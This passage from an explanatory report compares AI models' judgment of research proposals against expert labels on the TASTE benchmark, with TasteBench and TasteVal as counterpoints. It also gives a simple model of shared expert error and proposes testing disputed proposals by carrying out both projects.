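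The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on other tests. With 92 pairs, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Fable 5 matched only 48% when set to reason less. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when it compared two proposals and when it scored them one at a time.

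A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had put in enough effort to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might change both the models' scores and the labels.

### What a perfect judge would score

A low score on such a test could mean that the model judges badly, or that it judges well and the experts share errors. Some simple assumptions show how far the second possibility could go. Suppose that on a share s of the pairs every expert prefers the worse proposal, and that on the rest each expert independently picks the better one with probability a. Each label is one expert's choice. Two experts then agree at the observed rate if

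s + (1 − s)(a² + (1 − a)²) = 0.77

A perfect judge, who always picks the better proposal, matches the labels at a rate of (1 − s)a:

| Pairs on which all experts err | Another expert matches the label | A perfect judge matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| 10% | 77% | 76% |
| 20% | 77% | 66% |
| 25% | 77% | 61% |

If the experts' errors are all individual, a model that judges better than they do can score above 77%, which would show that it is better. If the experts share errors on a quarter of the pairs, a perfect judge would score about the same as Fable 5. The experts' agreement with each other is the same in every row, so it cannot show which row applies. Discussion before the final scores could remove individual errors, such as misreadings, but it could also spread a mistaken view from one researcher to another.

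Other evidence suggests that the models' low scores mostly reflect real weaknesses. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed more tended to match fewer labels. The order has no bearing on which proposal is better, so these changes are errors whatever the experts think. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. These findings make it unlikely that the current models are excellent judges whose skill the experts fail to recognize. They would be much weaker evidence about a future model that passed such checks and still matched only 60% of the labels.

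A model can beat a typical human judge at matching human labels if the labels combine many opinions. In *TasteBench* (2026), a model predicted which of two foods a tasting panel would like better on average. It was right 66.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the median panelist on the same kind of comparison. But the panel's average liking defined the correct answer, so any disagreement with it counted as an error. A whole panel can be wrong about the value of a research project, so a model that disagrees with the panel there could be right.

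Scoring results instead of opinions removes that limit. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same machine-learning problems and let them decide which experiments to run. A separate model wrote all the code so programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best expert attempt at each problem needed about 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

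Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose eight problems with quick, measurable results, whereas TASTE deals with questions that lack them. Opus 5.5 could therefore be better than experts at choosing experiments and still be worse at choosing safety projects. To find out, researchers could take pairs of proposals on which a model and the experts disagree, carry out both projects in each pair, and have people compare the results without knowing which project the model or the experts preferred. This would treat the experts' original labels as predictions to test, just like the model's.
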